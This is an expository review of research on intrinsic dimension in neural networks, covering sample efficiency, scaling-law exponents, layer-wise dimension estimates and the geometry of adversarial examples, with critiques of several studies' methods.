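Researchers use dimension estimates to argue about why neural networks learn from few images, what their layers do, and why tiny changes to a picture can make them misclassify it. A biased estimate can still support an argument that needs only a ranking or a trend, but some of these arguments need more than that.

### Generated images with known inputs

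Image classifiers often learn from a few hundred or a few thousand pictures per class. Pope and colleagues take this success as a sign that images have low intrinsic dimension, since the curse of dimensionality should make higher-dimensional data harder to learn from so few examples. To test this, they used BigGAN to generate pictures of two breeds of dog, basenjis and beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. They trained a standard classifier to tell the breeds apart and measured its error on 1,700 new pictures. The classifier needed more training pictures to reach the same error when the pictures were generated with more free inputs.

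With the number of free inputs held at 128, resizing the images to widths between 16 and 256 pixels made little difference to the number of training images needed.

This is the best evidence for the claim because it does not depend on an estimator such as MLE, which could not distinguish 64 free inputs from 128.

However, the experiment does not fully isolate dimension, because freeing more inputs also makes the pictures more varied. If each input has a standard deviation of 1, a typical list of inputs is 4 units from the centre with 16 free inputs and 11.3 with 128. Shrinking the 128 inputs to about a third of their size would equalise the spread and show whether dimension still mattered. The resizing test is also limited, because its method only copies or drops whole pixels. Enlarging a picture this way adds no detail, so the test shows that redundant pixels are harmless, which is less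 surprising than if the added pixels carried new information.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 pictures from their sets with 10 and 100 free inputs. They measured the statistical difference between 256 pictures from each trained model and 256 held-out ones. The difference was consistently smaller with 10 inputs. Part of the gap between the two sets may come from sampling variation, since two samples of 256 differ more when the pictures are more varied, even if the model is perfect. But the gap widened slightly as the training set grew, which sampling variation alone would not explain.

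Diffusion models may work well for reasons other than low dimension. *When Diffusion Model Can Ignore Dimension* (2026) relates the number of generation steps to the entropy of a hidden code, which is the amount of information needed to specify a picture. A code with 1,024 equally likely values has an entropy of 10 bits, however many pixels or dimensions the decoded pictures have.

### Photographs and medical scans

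For real images, the evidence is weaker. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers on random pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Datasets with higher estimated dimensions generally needed more training images, but some of the learning curves crossed when the training sets were small, and the results for SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer than their estimates suggested. With only four datasets, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The datasets also differ in many other ways, such as how cluttered the images are.

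A lower estimated dimension did not always come with higher accuracy. At k = 20, the estimate was 23 for CIFAR-100 and 26 for CIFAR-10, but the best published accuracy at the time was lower on CIFAR-100 (93.5% compared with 99.4%). The obvious reason is that CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, which the dimension of the images does not measure.

Pope and colleagues also added noise of known dimension to CIFAR-10, and classifiers mostly needed more data as that dimension rose. But noise both adds dimensions and hides the subject of a photograph, so either effect could explain this result.

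The estimated dimension of an image set only partly accounts for a network's error on new images. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, trained six networks on four sets of ordinary images and seven sets of radiology images, with 500 to 1,750 training images each. Among the ordinary sets, and separately among the radiology sets, error generally rose with the estimated dimension. But at a similar estimated dimension and the same sample size, error was much higher on the radiology images than on the ordinary ones.

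Konz and Mazurowski suggest that the labels explain part of the gap. A small tumour can change the correct label of a scan while leaving almost every pixel the same. They measure this with label sharpness K, which is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two sampled images with different labels. It was typically about 2.5 times as high for the medical sets. Their theory then gives an upper bound on the error of the form

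error ≤ constant × K × n^(−1/d)

where n is the number of training images. With n = 1,750, raising d from 10 to 20 increases this bound by a factor of 1.45, and raising it from 10 to infinity increases it by only 2.1. So in this theory, a difference of 2.5 in label sharpness matters more than any increase in dimension above 10.

Label sharpness does not explain the whole pattern. Konz and Mazurowski found that the logarithm of the error rose more steeply with dimension for medical images, but multiplying the bound by K only adds a constant to its logarithm, which does not change the slope. They allow that other factors may be involved. For example, the estimates may be wrong by different amounts, since with so few images, two sets with the same estimate could have quite different dimensions.

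### Predicting the scaling exponent

A more precise version of the claim predicts how quickly a network improves as it grows. The loss, a measure of a network's error, often falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is called the scaling exponent. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive α from the dimension d:

1. A network with N parameters can divide the manifold into about N cells and fit a separate linear function in each.
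2. In d dimensions, each cell has a width of about N^(−1/d).
3. A linear function differs from a smooth target by an amount proportional to the width squared.
4. The squared error is therefore proportional to the fourth power of the width, or N^(−4/d).

This gives α ≈ 4/d, which is 0.2 when d = 20 and 0.1 when d = 40. Halving the loss then takes 32 times as many parameters at d = 20 and 1,024 times as many at d = 40.

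Errors in d have a large effect on this calculation. TwoNN returns about 29 for 5,000 points on a 40-dimensional sphere. Using that estimate, halving the loss would take about 150 times as many parameters, instead of 1,024 times as many. Published estimates for MNIST differ much more. Halving the loss would take about ten times as many parameters with an MLE estimate of 13, but six billion times as many with FLIPD's estimate of about 130.

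Sharma and Kaplan measure d from the activations (the numbers that a layer outputs) in the last hidden layer rather than from the pixels, because a network can discard variation that is irrelevant to its task. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they cite a dimension of about 8 in that layer, far below most estimates for the photographs. They also cite an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate, which matches 4/8, although the dimension and the exponent come from different experiments.

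A low d measured inside the network can't fully explain why the network learned if training produced the low-dimensional representation, because the low dimension is then partly a result of that learning.

### Tests of the 4/d rule

Sharma and Kaplan tested the rule on artificial tasks in which "student" networks copied a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs. The exponents closely matched 4/d when d was the TwoNN estimate, but were larger than 4/d when d was the number of inputs. TwoNN may have underestimated the dimension, in which case some of the agreement came from its bias. Alternatively, the random teachers may not have depended fully on every input. Selecting the teachers more carefully brought the estimates closer to the number of inputs.

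The rule gives only a lower bound on the exponent, because a network can learn a simple target faster. Sharma and Kaplan built one target by adding a function of three inputs to a function of six others. The measured dimension was roughly that of both parts combined, but the exponent matched the one expected for the six-input part alone, since a network can learn the parts separately. If photographs have a similar structure, their total dimension would overstate how hard they are to learn.

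For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the scaling exponent α agreed well with the rule α ≈ 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. The trends for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN were less clear. For GPT-type language models, the rule and the published exponent of 0.076 imply a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. That is consistent with the bound α ≥ 4/d but not with the rule. The estimate also depended heavily on the sample. It fell to about 7 when all the activations came from a single passage of text.

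*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies similar reasoning to the number of training examples. As the dataset grows, the distance between a new example and the nearest training example shrinks at a rate that depends on d. The exponent again followed 4/d in the teacher–student experiments, but the relationship was less clear for image classifiers on standard datasets. Switching datasets or adding noise changed the exponent, while merging classes into broader categories did not. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the images than on the labels, even if, as Konz and Mazurowski propose, the labels affect the size of the error.

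Bahri and colleagues also identify conditions under which the exponent is 1 regardless of the data, for example when a small network has far more training data than it can use. An exponent measured under these conditions gives no information about dimension.

Particle physics provides a cleaner test because the dimension is known exactly. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to calculate quantities that determine how likely different particle collisions are. A collision that produces m particles has 3m − 4 degrees of freedom. The exponents generally fell as the number of particles rose, as the theory predicts, but they were often well above 4/d. In one eight-dimensional process, where 4/d is 0.5, the dataset exponent was 0.94. Extrapolating with 0.5 would have overestimated the training data needed for a given accuracy by a factor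 of 30.

Inferring the dimension from the exponent would be just as misleading. An exponent of 0.94 implies 4.3 dimensions for a process that has eight. The constant in the formula is also uncertain. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) and *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) both use 2/d for model size. The second paper gets a dimension of about 26 for language from the same exponent of 0.076, but only 5.7 from later experiments that balanced model size and training data better.

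Power laws may also have causes other than a smooth manifold. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) considers data made of clusters whose sizes follow a power law. In that case, the loss depends on both how many clusters the network has learned and how closely it fits each one. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) studies modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The dimension was undefined for this problem, but an estimator still returned a plausible number. The fitted exponent looked stable for any one problem size but changed by about half between sizes.

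More independent directions usually make a general function harder to learn. This trend has more support than the formula, and nobody can yet use a dimension estimate for photographs to calculate how many more images a network needs. A low dimension also does not guarantee easy learning, as Kiani and colleagues show with long one-dimensional curves.

### Dimension through the layers

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to the activations of each layer in image classifiers. The estimated dimension rose through the early layers and then fell, reaching its lowest value in the last hidden layer. Classifiers with a lower estimated dimension in that layer tended to make fewer errors on new images.

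Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, found similar curves for the ordinary and medical images from their other study. On average, the peak came 57% of the way through the network for ordinary images and 35% for medical ones, although the ranges for the two groups overlapped. The peak dimension was roughly twice the estimated dimension of the input images, and the correlation between the two was 0.89.

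A common interpretation is that the early layers separate useful features from irrelevant ones, such as brightness and contrast, and the later layers discard the irrelevant ones. On this view, the estimate rises because the separated features need more dimensions.

Schulte and Rügamer prove that the rise cannot be in the true dimension. Their proof uses the fact that almost every standard layer is Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a fixed factor L. This holds for convolutions, ReLU units, pooling and common forms of normalisation.

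Take an image x and its output f(x). Every image within distance r of x has an output within distance Lr of f(x). If P is the probability distribution of the inputs and Q is that of the outputs, then

Q(B(f(x), Lr)) ≥ P(B(x, r))

Suppose the images have four dimensions, so the right side shrinks like r⁴. If the outputs had five, the left side would shrink like r⁵ and fall below the right side for small enough r, which is impossible. The pointwise dimension therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next.

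The same argument applies to each piece of a union of manifolds. Schulte and Rügamer also estimated the dimension separately for several ImageNet classes in one classifier, and the estimates still rose, so mixing classes with different dimensions doesn't explain the pattern.

The proof does not show which of the estimates are wrong. If the estimate is 20 for the images and 39 at the peak, the true dimension of the images could be 100, with both estimates too low. The rise does mean that the estimator's proportional error differs between layers, so even comparing estimates between layers does not reliably show how the true dimension changes.

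### What the rise may measure

To find what causes the pattern, Schulte and Rügamer examined three language models on 10,000 text prompts. In the early layers, the distances to near and more distant neighbours grew by similar amounts. This raises any estimate based on ratios of these distances. For example, if the two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1.0 and 1.1, adding 1 to both reduces the ratio from 1.10 to 1.05, which roughly doubles the estimated dimension.

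The number of coordinates was 4,096 in every layer and the average angle between activations hardly varied, so neither could explain the change. The activations got longer, but uniform stretching doesn't change ratios of distances, so the stretching must have been stronger in some directions than in others.

The estimates closely followed the von Neumann entropy, which measures how evenly the variance is spread across directions. To compute it, one divides the eigenvalues by their sum to get shares p_i and calculates

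entropy = −(sum of p_i log p_i)

The entropy is 0 if all the variance lies in one direction and log m if it is spread equally over m directions. Like the dimension estimates, the entropy rose and then fell across the layers of image classifiers. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest reading the layer-wise estimates as a sign of how the variance is distributed. They have not proved that the entropy and the estimates must move together.

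Defenders of layer-wise estimates can reply that a dimension measured at a finite scale is still informative. Suppose the activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in ten directions and 0.1 in thirty others. The true dimension is 40, but the participation ratio is only 10.6, and a neighbour method would also mostly miss the weak directions if the points were far enough apart. If the next layer stretches the weak directions tenfold, the participation ratio rises to 40. The true dimension has not changed, but the thirty directions that barely affected the first estimate now vary as much as the other ten.

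This reply is reasonable, and a further argument supports it. Schulte and Rügamer show that a language model's activations have a true dimension of zero in every layer, because text consists of discrete tokens. The same is true of image networks, although they exempt them, because rounding makes the set of stored images finite. Any useful comparison between layers therefore has to use a larger scale.

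However, the reply supports a more modest claim, that the rise shows some directions have become larger relative to others. This would be consistent with the network separating brightness from shape, but does not show that it does so. As a test, one could rescale each layer's activations so that every direction with any variance has the same variance, then repeat the estimates. This rescaling is linear and invertible, so it preserves the true dimension. If the rise disappeared, the spread of variance would explain it.

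Estimates in the last hidden layer can be accurate when the dimension is low and known. Bahl and colleagues studied processes with 2 to 11 degrees of freedom and found that TwoNN recovered the expected dimension in well-trained networks, though it slightly overestimated the dimension in some networks with large training sets. The estimates may not be as accurate for photographs, which probably vary in more ways.

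### Adversarial examples and accepted images

An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a confidence above 0.9. They propose that adversarial examples exist because these manifolds have too many dimensions. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) had already studied the "effective dimension" of high-confidence sets.

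To sample the set for a class, such as cats, they follow these steps:

1. Start with random noise, in which every pixel value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
2. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the network's confidence that the image is a cat.
3. Reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the confidence exceeds 0.9.

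They then compare these samples with real photographs of the same class. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, the real photographs of a class had a participation ratio of about 10 and a TwoNN estimate of about 20. The images accepted by a standard network with no protection against adversarial examples had a participation ratio of about 3,060 and a TwoNN estimate of at least 500. Most of these accepted images looked like noise.

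Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills nearly all of image space, so every image is close to the accepted set of every class. A small change is then enough to move an image of a dog into the accepted set for cats.

Networks with lower-dimensional accepted sets should therefore be harder to fool. The paper compared 18 networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy did have lower-dimensional samples, although nobody had trained them to lower the dimension. Even for the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250 and the TwoNN estimate about 150, well above the values for photographs.

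### Why the accepted set always has full dimension

These estimates hide the fact that the accepted set has the same dimension for every continuous classifier that accepts at least one image. Salvatore and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definition of the set. If a network accepts an image with a confidence of 0.92, sufficiently small changes to any of the pixels will leave the confidence above 0.9. The accepted set therefore contains a small region with as many dimensions as there are pixel values. For CIFAR-10, the set's dimension is 3,072, whether or not the network is robust.

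The true dimension therefore can't explain why some networks are easier to fool than others. The figures of 3,060 and 250 measure how widely the samples are spread, which depends on how the search found them.

A standard network accepts a noise image after only a small change to the image, so the samples stay close to the noise they started from. The table compares the reported figures with values calculated for a million unaltered images of pure noise. CLIP is a model that matches images to text, and its accepted set is the images that closely match a given phrase.

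| Network and images | Measure | Reported | Pure noise, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | Participation ratio | About 3,060 | About 3,060 |
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | TwoNN | At least 500 | About 470 |
| Standard network, ImageNet | Participation ratio | Over 130,000 | About 131,000 |
| CLIP, 224 by 224 pixels | Participation ratio | Over 135,000 | About 131,000 |
| CLIP, 224 by 224 pixels | TwoNN | At least 3,450 | About 3,500 |

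The close match suggests that these figures mostly reflect the starting noise. That would also explain why CLIP's results were about the same for a meaningless string of letters as for a phrase like "a photo of a bedroom".

A large spread does not show that the accepted set fills image space either. If 4,000 tiny balls were scattered at random among all possible CIFAR-sized images, their centres would have a participation ratio of about 1,740, although the balls could occupy almost none of the space. Conversely, a single small ball has all 3,072 dimensions but can be far from nearly every image. For example, a ball of radius 1 in the middle of image space is about 15 units from a typical noise image.

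The theoretical argument in the paper has the same gap. It models the accepted set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid, and in this model a random image gets closer to the set as d rises. But the distance also depends on the ellipsoid's size. With 3,072 dimensions and a typical radius of 1, the expected squared distance is about 470, only slightly less than the 512 for a very small ellipsoid with few dimensions. The large drop in the paper's example depends on choosing radii between 6 and 30.

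The comparison with human perception is also uneven, because the figure of 20 describes photographs people have taken, whereas the figure of 3,060 describes every image a network would accept. People still recognise a cat after small changes to any of the pixels, which is why adversarial examples are surprising. The set of images that people would confidently call cats therefore also has full dimension.

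### What survives of the claim

The defence of layer-wise estimates also applies here, because an accepted set can have full dimension and still be so thin in most directions that it looks low-dimensional at any practical scale. One could measure this thinness by moving in random directions from each accepted image and recording how far the confidence stays above 0.9. One would also need samples that do not all start from noise.

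The correlation across the 18 networks may arise because the search moved the noise further for more robust networks. For the most robust, it moved the noise by a squared distance of about 600, more than the typical 512 between two random images. For the least robust, the distance was close to zero. Noise must change much more before a robust network confidently classifies it as a cat, and samples that move further can lose more of their initial spread.

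The networks do differ in this way, but the difference is close to what robustness means. Salvatore and colleagues found that the distance from noise to an accepted set closely tracks the distance from a photograph to that set, and a network is robust when the nearest misclassified image is far away. Any explanation of adversarial examples would predict the same correlation, including the rival theory that networks rely on patterns that predict the class but that people can't see.

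The confidence threshold may also exaggerate the contrast between standard and robust networks. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs, but robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident even when they are right. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's accepted set and keeps only images for which its confidence is unusually high. Setting the threshold at each network's typical confidence would make the comparison fairer.

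Some samples provide evidence that does not depend on a dimension estimate. In the most robust networks, searches that started from pure noise sometimes ended in a recognisable deer, dog or horse. This happened only in the classes with the least spread, such as deer, whose samples had a participation ratio of 80 in one network. For those classes, the images that the network classifies with high confidence have begun to resemble the images that people would place in the same class.
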